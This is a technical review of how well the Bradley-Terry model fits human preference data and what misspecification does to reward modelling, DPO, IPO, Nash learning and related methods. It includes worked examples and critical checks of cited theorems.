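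Researchers could instead learn the curve from the data. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, first fits the scores using the logistic curve, then replaces the curve with the non-decreasing one that best matches the observed win rates, refits the scores, and repeats. This improved predictions for football, baseball and tennis, but the experiments didn't include human votes on text. A learned curve can't correct for cycles or position effects, because its predictions still depend only on the difference between two scores.

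### Votes without a winner

The basic Bradley-Terry model gives ties a probability of zero, but voters often choose them. Of the arena votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is about absolute quality, which Bradley-Terry scores can't represent because lowering both by the same amount doesn't change any prediction.

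Researchers must decide how to handle these votes before fitting the formula. According to Ameli and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses only votes with a winner. The choice affects the scores. Suppose A wins 50% of votes, B wins 20%, and 30% are ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a win rate of 65% and a lead of 0.62 units. Dropping them gives A a win rate of 71% and a lead of 0.92 units.

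Some extensions of Bradley-Terry predict ties directly. In one, a voter declares a tie whenever the noisy difference between two scores is smaller than a fixed threshold. Ameli and colleagues found that models with a single tie parameter had errors of more than 10% on Arena ties. When they let the threshold vary between pairs of chatbots, the error fell by a factor of about 100. Extra parameters always help a model fit the same data, but such a large improvement suggests that ties depend on more than the difference in strength. Two equally strong chatbots might tie more often if they write similar answers than if their styles differ.

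### Changing prompts and uneven match-ups

A leaderboard also needs its votes to come from comparable conditions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million Arena comparisons and found several problems. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The Arena's prompts changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, so their scores depended on older prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When they removed D before the second task became common, B's score still benefited from its early wins, and the final ranking changed.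 The simulation shows how rankings can be distorted, but it doesn't measure how wrong the real ones were.

The Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. If Bradley-Terry held exactly, this uneven sampling would make some scores less precise without biasing them. But when the formula is wrong, the scores depend on which models are compared with each other.

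Tang and colleagues constructed an extreme example with five competitors. The table shows four of them, relabeled. A does at least as well as B against every opponent, but the data contain only three of the six possible pairs.

| Pair | In the data? | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| C over D | Yes | 51% | 51% |
| B over D | Yes | 99% | 99% |
| A over B | No | 60% | 2% |
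| A over D | No | 99% | 71% |
| B over C | No | 60% | 99% |

B gets a very high score because it was compared with D, which it almost always beats. A would have beaten D just as often but was never compared with it. The formula fits every observed pair perfectly, so no test on this data could reveal the mistake.

Companies could also choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 models before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates a model's strength, even if Bradley-Terry describes every vote exactly. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies.

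### Responses to the same prompt

The Arena results may not apply to reward models, which have to predict choices between responses to the same prompt. As explained earlier, the formula can hold on every prompt and still fail for comparisons between models, because those comparisons average over prompts.

Developers can check whether a reward model is calibrated. If it predicts a 75% win rate for a group of pairs, annotators should choose the higher-scoring response in about 75% of them. But good calibration is weak evidence for the Bradley-Terry formula. If the true rate were 95% for half of the pairs and 55% for the other half, the model would still look calibrated. Poor calibration is also hard to interpret, because a model that has overfitted its training data can be overconfident even when the formula is right.

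A direct test would need votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. If Makur and Singh's approximate threshold applies to so few items, detecting a typical error of three percentage points among four responses would take roughly 300 to 600 votes on each of the six pairs. MultiPref has four votes per pair and only two responses per prompt. Researchers could use fewer votes per pair if they summed the test statistic over many prompts, because the noise would partly cancel.

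## What happens to training when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong?

Training can run without visible errors even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Maximum likelihood still gives every response a score, and training still moves the language model towards the highest-scoring responses. The harm depends on how the scores are wrong and how training uses them.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

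With enough data, maximum likelihood finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true win rates. Suppose annotators compare responses $a$ and $b$ with frequency $n_{ab}$, and $a$ wins with probability $p_{ab}$. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ab}\left[p_{ab}\log\frac{p_{ab}}{q_{ab}}+(1-p_{ab})\log\frac{1-p_{ab}}{1-q_{ab}}\right],\qquad q_{ab}=\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

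The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the true win rate and the predicted one. It is zero when they match, but it doesn't measure whether the predicted winner is correct. Predicting 95% when the true rate is 99% gives a divergence about eight times as large as predicting 48% when the true rate is 52%, even though only the second error reverses the preference.

The fitted reward also depends on the frequencies $n_{ab}$, as earlier examples showed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that it therefore depends on which model generated the responses. The clearest example is a preference cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

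| Pair | True rate | Fitted rate, all pairs equally common | Fitted rate, A–B four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66.7% | 50% | 61.1% |
| B over C | 66.7% | 50% | 44.4% |
| C over A | 66.7% | 50% | 44.4% |

With equal sampling, all three responses get the same score. With extra A–B comparisons, the scores are 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B. This uneven sampling could easily arise by accident if the model that generated the data produced A and B 44% of the time each and C 11% of the time.

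Training then magnifies the difference. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model produces A 90% of the time, although annotators choose C over A two-thirds of the time. If the developer collected new comparisons from this trained model, most would be between A and C, and the next fit would rank C first. With repeated training, the model's favoured response could keep changing, following the cycle of preferences.

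Fitting a separate reward model instead of using DPO doesn't avoid the problem in theory, because both methods minimise the same loss. Guo (2026) argues otherwise in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, claiming that if a fraction $\gamma$ of votes are random, DPO's loss of reward is proportional to $\gamma$, but RLHF's is at most proportional to $\gamma^2$ when the reward network is large enough to represent nearly the true reward. However, being able to represent the true reward doesn't make the network learn it. If annotators prefer A 90% of the time and 10% of votes are replaced by coin flips, A wins 86% of the recorded votes. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss then gives a score gap of 1.82 instead of 2.20 with either method. RLHF did better in Guo's simulations (0.872 against 0.821 for DPO at $\gamma=0.1$, with a medium-sized network), but something else must explain the difference,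 perhaps how the networks were trained.

### Preferences that are nearly certain

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a completely certain preference, because $\sigma(z)$ is below 1 for every finite score gap $z$. If annotators always prefer A to B, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

This disables the KL penalty. For a true win rate of $p$, the fitted gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting it into the solution of the RLHF objective gives

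$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ normally keeps the trained model closer to the reference. But when $p=1$, the right-hand side is infinite for every $\beta$, so the model stops giving B. Sun and colleagues attribute this warning about DPO to Azar and colleagues (2023).

Sparse data can produce the same effect when preferences are uncertain. With one vote per pair, the preferred response's observed win rate is always 100%, even if its true rate is 60%. In practice, sharing parameters across prompts and stopping training early keep the gaps from becoming enormous, but these limits, rather than $\beta$, then determine how far DPO moves the model. Training a separate reward model also pushes the gaps wider, but its scores are finite and fixed before reinforcement learning starts, so the KL penalty still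 limits how far the policy moves.

Azar and colleagues responded with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which rewards a response for its win rate instead of its Bradley-Terry score. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state it in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\text{ beats }y')\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

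where $\mu$ is a fixed opponent, such as the model that generated the data. Win rates can't exceed 1, so the reward is bounded. The corresponding loss for a single comparison is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss rises again once the difference between the two responses passes $1/(2\beta)$, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The table shows the trained model's odds of A over B when the reference model and the opponent both produce each response half the time.

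| True win rate of A | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=10$ | IPO, $\beta=1$ | IPO, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 1.65 | 1.05 |

IPO barely distinguishes a 90% preference from a 99% one, and its results still depend on how responses are sampled. In the cycle above, if the opponent gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C has the highest win rate (62%) only because it beats A.

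Later work has kept IPO's use of win rates but changed the opponent. Munos and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that an online version of IPO, which compares responses from the model being trained, approximates the equilibrium their method is designed to find. This finding supports IPO's objective but also suggests its fixed opponent is worth replacing.

### When the right order is enough

A Bradley-Terry fit can still rank responses correctly when its link function is wrong, and a correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several sampled responses. Suppose the true win rate is some increasing function of the difference in true scores. A better response then has a higher average win rate, and if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by that average, as explained earlier. The ranking can still be wrong if annotators compare some pairs more often than others,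 and no correct ranking exists if the preferences form a cycle.

Sun and colleagues try to prove a more general result, assuming only that annotators become more likely to choose the better response as the gap between the responses' true scores grows. Both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this assumption. In their theorem, a model that agrees with the annotators' labels often enough will usually also agree with the true order.

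The theorem requires very high agreement, at least $1-\delta\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ below 0.15 and $\delta$ below 1, so it never applies when agreement is 85% or less. The repeated choices described earlier suggest that even a perfect model would predict a person's next choice only 68% to 80% of the time. Even at 99% agreement, the overall bound guarantees the right order for at most 60% of pairs, compared with 50% from guessing. Learning only an order is a sound idea, but this theorem gives little assurance about human data.

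Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier in more than 12,000 setups, varying the base model, the dataset, the amount and quality of the labels, and the way they chose pairs. The classifier reads one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of a win serve as the response's score. An existing reward model served as the ground truth. It supplied the labels, with added noise, and then scored the response that each new reward model chose from 500 candidates.

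The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. That result may not transfer to people, because the simulated annotators were built with a common standard for all responses, and people have no obvious common standard for a recipe and a piece of legal advice.

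None of the 12,000 setups tests a wrong Bradley-Terry model, because the simulated annotators chose the better response with a probability given by the logistic function of the score difference, exactly as the model assumes. The experiments show that even when the model is correct, its usual loss isn't always the best way to learn an order.

Ranking responses correctly is not enough when training has to weigh one outcome against another. The spacing between scores matters under a KL penalty, as the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 4 showed. It also matters when choosing between models with varied output. Suppose one model's responses always score 1, while another's score 9 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest. The second model has the higher average, 2 against 1. If the reward model gives the best responses 3 instead of 9, the ranking stays the same, but the second model's average falls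 to 0.2 and the first model looks better.

### Training on win rates instead of scores

In the same example, the model with the higher average score would lose 62% of direct comparisons, even if Bradley-Terry described every choice exactly. Munos and colleagues note that maximising reward and maximising the win rate can conflict in this way, and they choose the win rate. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. It then looks for the model that does best against its strongest opponent:

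$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium and wins at least half the time against every alternative. For the cycle above, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. Collecting extra A–B comparisons doesn't change the equilibrium, because the win rates stay the same. In the earlier example where a majority preferred A to each alternative but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first, the equilibrium always gives A.

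During training, the current model and an opponent each write a response, and the reward is the predicted chance that the current model's response wins. In the main version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one. Munos and colleagues prove that, when every response has its own adjustable probability, the final model converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. Many older algorithms guarantee this only for an average of all past models, which would be impractical to store.

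They also argue that the equilibrium treats a divided population more fairly. In their example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle. Maximising the Bradley-Terry reward selects one response every time if a particular group is slightly smaller than the others, and a different response every time if that group is slightly larger. A shift of one percentage point in group size barely moves the equilibrium from giving each response a third of the time. The contrast is this sharp only because the example omits the KL penalty. The fitted scores are about 0.01, 0 and −0.01, so with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, RLHF would give the responses 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

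The method's main weakness is that it needs win rates for pairs that nobody compared. Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, so the preference model has to infer any cycle from comparisons on other prompts.

### Models that can represent cycles

Reading responses in pairs is also expensive. Ranking 64 responses takes 64 scores from a reward model but 2,016 comparisons from a preference model. The General Preference Model (GPM), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose, reads each response once and gives it a short vector instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

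$$s_{ij}=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}=|v_i||v_j|\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the vector's angle. Each response beats those up to half a turn ahead of it. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° therefore produces a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case: if every vector has the form $(r,1)$, the formula reduces to $r_i-r_j$. Longer vectors add further circles, and with enough of them the model can match any set of win rates strictly between 0 and 1.

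A single circle has no place for a response that beats every member of a cycle, because the cycle doesn't fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this and propose a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$s_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+v_i^\top W v_j$$

where $W$ is a matrix that makes the second term change sign when $i$ and $j$ swap places. The hybrid rests on a theorem that splits any set of log-odds into a ranking and a remainder. Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 1, B beats C with log-odds of 1, and A and C are even. Each response's average log-odds, counting 0 against itself, are 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. Subtracting the differences between these averages leaves a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 0.67 each.

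These averages depend on which responses they include, so the split between ranking and cycle depends on that choice as well as on people's preferences. The split was also imperfect in practice. The vectors must average to zero to hold only the cyclic part, but in one trained hybrid they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may have captured some of the ranking.

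### Benchmark gains and artificial cycles

The figures below are accuracies. For the new methods, each range covers results at different vector lengths. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the RewardBench and artificial-cycle tests, and Huang and colleagues retrained all the models for RewardBench 2.

| Test | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3% to 82.3% | – |
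| RewardBench | Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.4% to 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3% to 56.4% | 57.1% to 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 8B | 70.1% | 69.7% to 70.1% | 70.7% to 71.0% |
| Four sets of artificial cycles | Gemma 2B | 50.0% to 62.9% | 100% | – |

GPM's large gain with Gemma on RewardBench almost disappeared on RewardBench 2, and the hybrid's gains there were also small. Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, though the differences between models are somewhat more precise because every model was tested on the same prompts. Huang and colleagues highlight the hybrid's advantage on prompts with several equally good answers. With Llama, it scored 74.51% on these, against 73.53% for Bradley-Terry. The percentages imply 102 prompts, so the hybrid got one more right than Bradley-Terry did.

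These gains also don't show that human preferences contain cycles. Most RewardBench 2 questions require a model to pick the right answer from four, and a model that gives each answer a single score could do this perfectly. The gains may have come from a more flexible model being easier to train.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To build an artificial cycle, researchers choose three responses so that A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. They then discard the record of which criterion applied to each pair. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, which can order at most two of the three pairs correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 66.7%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues drew their test pairs from the training dataset, so GPM's 100% accuracy shows that it can store cycles but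 is little evidence that it can predict new ones.

Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the other three on every criterion. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, which a model gets by recognising the best response and guessing on the cycle formed by the other three. It then rose towards 100%. The hybrid learned the best response faster than GPM and ended with higher accuracy. These results confirm the mathematics, but on data that were built to match it.

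After Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used GPM to train a language model for three rounds, it beat Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval's raw win rate in all four comparisons. But GPM also produced longer responses, and it lost all four comparisons once the benchmark adjusted for length. With preference models based on Gemma, Huang and colleagues' full method had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. Their method also changes the training schedule, emphasising the ranking early and the cycles later. LLM judges decided every comparison on both benchmarks.

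### Keeping several criteria separate

If cycles come from merging several criteria into one verdict, another remedy is to keep the criteria separate. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) proposed the Blackwell winner, a policy chosen to do well on every criterion against every opponent. In a user study on autonomous driving, this policy outperformed the von Neumann winner, the single-criterion equilibrium that Nash learning is designed to find.

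Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, adapt the idea to language models. Their Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_k\,\min_{\pi'}\Big(P^k(\pi\text{ beats }\pi'\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $P^k$ is the win rate on criterion $k$. The model faces its worst criterion for each prompt and the toughest opponent that stays near the reference model. The KL term now restrains the opponent, and it makes the opponent easy to calculate. If the model beats one response 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, and the reference model gives both equally often, then with $\beta=0.1$ the opponent gives the first one 55 times as often as the second. The algorithm, called PROSPER, can therefore reweight samples from the reference model instead of training a second language model.

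Zhang, Yu and colleagues took the criteria from checklists that a language model wrote for each prompt. An LLM judge then compared responses on each item. Judging items separately produced fewer cycles than giving one overall verdict, but didn't eliminate them. The table shows scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adjusted for style or length.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
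| No further training | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| Weighted average of checklist items | 43.9 | 17.2 |
| One overall verdict, toughest opponent | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| Worst item, fixed opponent | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| Worst item, toughest opponent (PROSPER) | 46.1 | 37.6 |

The fixed-opponent version is the nearest of these to IPO. It came within 0.6 points of PROSPER on Arena-Hard but fell 4 points behind on AlpacaEval, where a single overall verdict did slightly better than both. The table supports avoiding a weighted average, but it doesn't show that the full solution is worth its complexity. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged the responses on both benchmarks, so these results don't show that people would prefer the trained model's responses.

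### From n log n to n² comparisons?

Guo claims that any misspecification sharply raises the number of comparisons needed to rank $n$ responses:

$$\frac{n\log n}{\Delta^2}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac{n^2}{\gamma^2}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two true scores, and $\gamma$ is the largest error in any win rate under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. For 500 responses, $n\log n$ is about 3,100 and $n^2$ is 250,000.

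The claim assumes that every response has its own score, the goal is to rank all responses correctly, annotators compare pairs chosen uniformly at random, and an adversary chooses the most damaging departures from the formula. Guo acknowledges that choosing pairs more cleverly could avoid the jump. For finite $n$, the thesis places the threshold near $\gamma=\Delta/n$ instead of at zero, but with 500 responses and a smallest gap of 0.008, that is only 0.000016.

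If the win rates of different pairs are unrelated, annotators have to compare every pair, and the number of pairs grows as $n^2$. But a small misspecification leaves most of the relationship between win rates intact. If every true win rate is within two percentage points of a Bradley-Terry model's prediction, the model can misorder only pairs for which it predicts a win rate between 48% and 52%.

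The proof doesn't establish the $n^2$ rate either. In the main argument, the adversary ensures that only comparisons involving at least one of two neighbouring responses can reveal their order. These make up about $4/n$ of all comparisons, so collecting a fixed number of them takes a total proportional to $n$, not $n^2$. The appendix derives a requirement of $\log n/(4\gamma^2)$ comparisons, then equates it with $n^2/\gamma^2$. For $n=500$ and $\gamma=0.08$, the first is about 240 and the second about 39 million. The final formula also implies that worse misspecification requires fewer comparisons, because the appendix uses $\gamma$ as the margin by which one response beats another, and larger margins are easier to detect.

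In Guo's simulations, the number of comparisons did jump when $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 0.01, from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. At $\gamma=0.01$, five times as many items needed about 25 times as many comparisons, consistent with $n^2$ scaling. But both totals are only about 1/6,500 of $n^2/\gamma^2$, so the formula is not a reliable way to estimate how much data to collect. The thesis nevertheless recommends about 15,000 comparisons in a worked example with $\gamma=0.08$, which is the formula's value for roughly ten items. Dividing that value by 6,500 to match the simulations would give about two comparisons.

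The worked example also infers $\gamma$ from how often annotators agree. Guo converts a kappa of about 0.65 into a $\gamma$ of 0.08 to 0.12, without giving a formula for the conversion. No formula could work, because agreement and misspecification can vary independently:

| How annotators choose | Kappa | Misspecification $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores 1.39 apart in every pair | 0.36 | 0 |
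| Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores 2.23 apart in every pair | 0.65 | 0 |
| Everyone always follows the same cycle | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, each prompt has two responses, and all disagreement is the noise that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the last row, annotators agree perfectly, but any set of scores gives at least one of the three winners a predicted win rate of 50% or less. Estimating $\gamma$ would instead require the direct test from the previous section, with votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

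## Do language-model features have the distributions that theorems assume?

A reward model scores a new response from its feature vector, so theorems about reward models make assumptions about features as well as annotators. The assumptions about features range from mild, such as a limit on a vector's length, to very specific, such as round clusters of vectors at right angles to each other. They are easier to check than assumptions about annotators, because anyone with an open-weight model can compute its feature vectors.

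### Two meanings of "subexponential"

A Gaussian (normal) variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lands more than $t$ from zero with a probability that falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. A variable is sub-Gaussian if its extreme values become rare at least that fast, apart from a change of scale. More generally, $X$ is $\alpha$-subexponential, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, if some finite $t$ satisfies

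$$\mathbb{E}\exp\big((|X|/t)^\alpha\big)\le 2$$

The probability that $|X|$ exceeds $s$ is then at most $2\exp(-(s/t)^\alpha)$. Variables with $\alpha=2$ are sub-Gaussian, and smaller values of $\alpha$ allow heavier tails. All three examples below have a standard deviation of 1. The last column is for a feature vector with 4,096 entries.

| Distribution | Largest $\alpha$ that fits | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Expected entries above 5 |
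|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in $7\times10^{22}$ | 0.002 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 1 | 1 in 1,180 | 1 in 1.4 million | 3.5 |
| Two-sided Weibull, shape ½ | ½ | 1 in 141 | 1 in 1,100 | 29 |

The word "subexponential" has two nearly opposite meanings. In work on error bounds, it usually means that a distribution's tails are no heavier than exponential ($\alpha=1$). In the study of heavy tails, it describes distributions whose tails are heavier than any exponential, where a large total usually comes from one huge value. The Laplace distribution fits only the first meaning, and the Weibull example fits only the second. Assuming that features are $\alpha$-subexponential allows heavy tails if $\alpha$ is below 1, but it excludes power laws, such as a tail that falls as $t^{-3}$.

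The features of a real model are always sub-Gaussian because they are bounded. In LLaMA models, the last step before the output layer rescales each vector so that its root-mean-square entry is 1, then multiplies the entries by learned weights. Before that multiplication, no entry of a 4,096-entry vector can exceed 64. The size of the constant $t$ is therefore more useful to know than whether the features are sub-Gaussian. For $\alpha=2$, $t$ is 1.63 for a standard Gaussian, but a cap of 64 guarantees only that $t$ is below 77.

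### Easily separated behaviours come first

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) uses $\alpha$-subexponential features to study how fast DPO learns. Its task comes from Anthropic's Persona dataset, which has, for each trait or belief, 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement, and the preferred answer is "Yes" if the statement fits the trait and "No" otherwise. The data are artificial, since a language model wrote the statements and no human chose the preferred answers.

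In the theory, only the output layer is trained, so each prompt keeps a fixed feature vector $g(x)$. Each answer is a single token, so DPO reduces to logistic regression on $g(x)$. In ordinary preference data, by contrast, each response has its own feature vector.

At the start of training, every comparison has the same weight, so the first update is proportional to $b$, the average vector of the "Yes" prompts minus that of the "No" prompts. If several behaviours are trained together, the update follows the average $\bar b$ of their vectors $b_i$, and behaviour $i$ improves in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. If two behaviours have vectors at right angles, with lengths 4 and 1, these products are 8 and 0.5, so the first initially improves 16 times as fast. This calculation uses only averages, so it holds whatever the distribution of the features.

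As predicted, the loss on Llama-2-7B fell faster for behaviours whose "Yes" and "No" prompts were further apart, whether Im and Li trained only the output layer or the whole network. They found the same pattern with Mistral-7B. DPO may therefore first learn whatever is easiest to separate, even if annotators care more about something else.

The tail assumption matters for later steps. If the two averages are $d^\Delta$ apart in $d$ dimensions, a theorem limits how far the output weights can move in a given number of steps, in proportion to $d^{\Delta-1/2}$. With $n$ prompts, the limit can fail with probability at most

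$$2n\exp\!\big(-c'd^{\alpha/4}\big)+4\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\,d^{\alpha\Delta}}{4c_v\sqrt d}\Big)$$

where $c'$ and $c_v$ are constants. The first term covers the risk that some feature vector is unusually long. The table gives its value for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, assuming $c'=1$.

| $\alpha$ | $d^{\alpha/4}$ | First term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | $3\times10^{-25}$ |
| 1 | 8 | 0.67 |
| ½ | 2.8 | 118 |

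A bound above 1 on a probability is useless. To bring the first term below 5%, a model would need about 12,600 dimensions for $\alpha=1$, slightly more than the largest GPT-3 has, and about 160 million for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. But the rescaling step already limits the length of every vector, so the proof doesn't need this term for a real model, and heavy tails in individual entries don't weaken the proof at this point.

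The second term is too optimistic, even for Gaussian features. It should cover the errors in the two averages, but the proof uses a formula for the error along a single fixed direction. With 500 prompts on each side and a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, the error in each average is typically about 0.04 along one direction. The full error vector typically has a length of about 2.9, because small errors in thousands of directions add up.

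A limit on how far the weights move doesn't prove that separated behaviours are learned faster, so Im and Li also give a minimum rate at which the decision boundary turns towards the direction that joins the two averages. If the boundary starts at right angles to that direction, the turn their formula guarantees by the end of the period it covers is less than half a degree (a cosine similarity of at most 0.0064), whatever the number of dimensions.

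Their theorem about accuracy guarantees even less. It applies only to examples far enough from the ideal boundary, and the required distance is always greater than the maximum length the proof allows for a feature vector, so no example qualifies. The calculation for the first update and the experiments therefore support the claim that separated behaviours come first, but the theorems about later steps do not.

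### How much data do more values need?

In a later theory, Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, ask how much data DPO needs when a dataset mixes $K$ different values. Each value has two clusters of feature vectors, one for statements that agree with it and one for statements that don't:

$$g(x)\sim\mathcal N\big(b\pm c_i,\;v^2I\big)$$

The vector $b$ is common to all clusters and has length between ¼ and ½. The vectors $c_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $b$ and to each other. The spread $v$ is the same in every direction, so the clusters are round. Each cluster supplies $Q$ examples, so there are $N=2KQ$ in total.

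An example's margin $r_j$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference model. When only the output layer is trained, margins change at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dr_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\,(y_{w,j}-y_{l,j})\cdot(y_{w,i}-y_{l,i})\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training and each $y$ is a vector that identifies an answer token. One example affects another only if they share answer tokens and their feature vectors are not at right angles. Most of the help for a value therefore comes from its own $2Q$ examples, but the update averages over all $2KQ$. With ten values instead of one, each margin grows about a tenth as fast.

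The main theorem bounds the error on new examples by

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

Here are the cluster sizes that bring this bound down to 5%:

| Number of values $K$ | Examples per cluster $Q$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 764 |
| 10 | 880 |
| 100 | 995 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per cluster. This is the paper's main prediction, that the data needed per value grows with the logarithm of the number of values. (An earlier version had $e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$ in place of $e^{-Q/45}$, which kept the bound above 1 until about 5.6 billion examples per cluster.)

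An "error" here is a new example on which training failed to move the model towards the preferred answer. A model can make no such errors and still give wrong answers, because the theorem stops when training margins are at most $\ln 3$. By then, training can have reversed the reference model's preference on a training example only if that model favoured the rejected answer by less than $3^{1/\beta}$ to 1, which is 3 to 1 for $\beta=1$ and 59,049 to 1 for $\beta=0.1$.

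The guarantee can also fail with a probability of up to

$$8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\Big(\frac{c\sqrt Q}{5},\frac{Q^{3/4}}{256}\Big)\Big)$$

Even for a single value and a favourable constant $c$, this bound stays above 1 until $Q$ reaches about 143,000. Two clusters of that size would need more examples than all the comparisons in Community Alignment. The paper's appendix gives a tighter version. If we leave out a term with an unspecified constant, its bound on the failure probability drops below 1 at between about 540 and 2,800 examples per cluster, depending on how often different values share answer tokens.

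The theorem requires at least one example per cluster for every five dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that means 820 examples per cluster, but Persona has only 500 statements on each side, and the experiments used 450 of them for training. With eight values and clusters of that size, the main bound on the error is 147, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. In the experiments, the error was 5.6% for Mistral-7B and 18.3% for Qwen3-8B.

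Another condition allows at most four values to share an answer token, but the Persona task uses "Yes" and "No" as the answers for every trait. This violation may do little harm if the data is balanced, because another trait's "Yes" prompts raise a "Yes" prompt's margin through the shared vector $b$, and its "No" prompts lower it by about the same amount.

### What the measured embeddings look like

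Im and Li examined the geometry of Llama-3.1-8B's feature vectors, or embeddings, for Persona statements. Embeddings of statements about different traits had a high average cosine similarity, which fell to nearly zero when they subtracted the component common to all embeddings. This suggests that the embeddings share a component and that the rest of each one is mostly specific to its trait.

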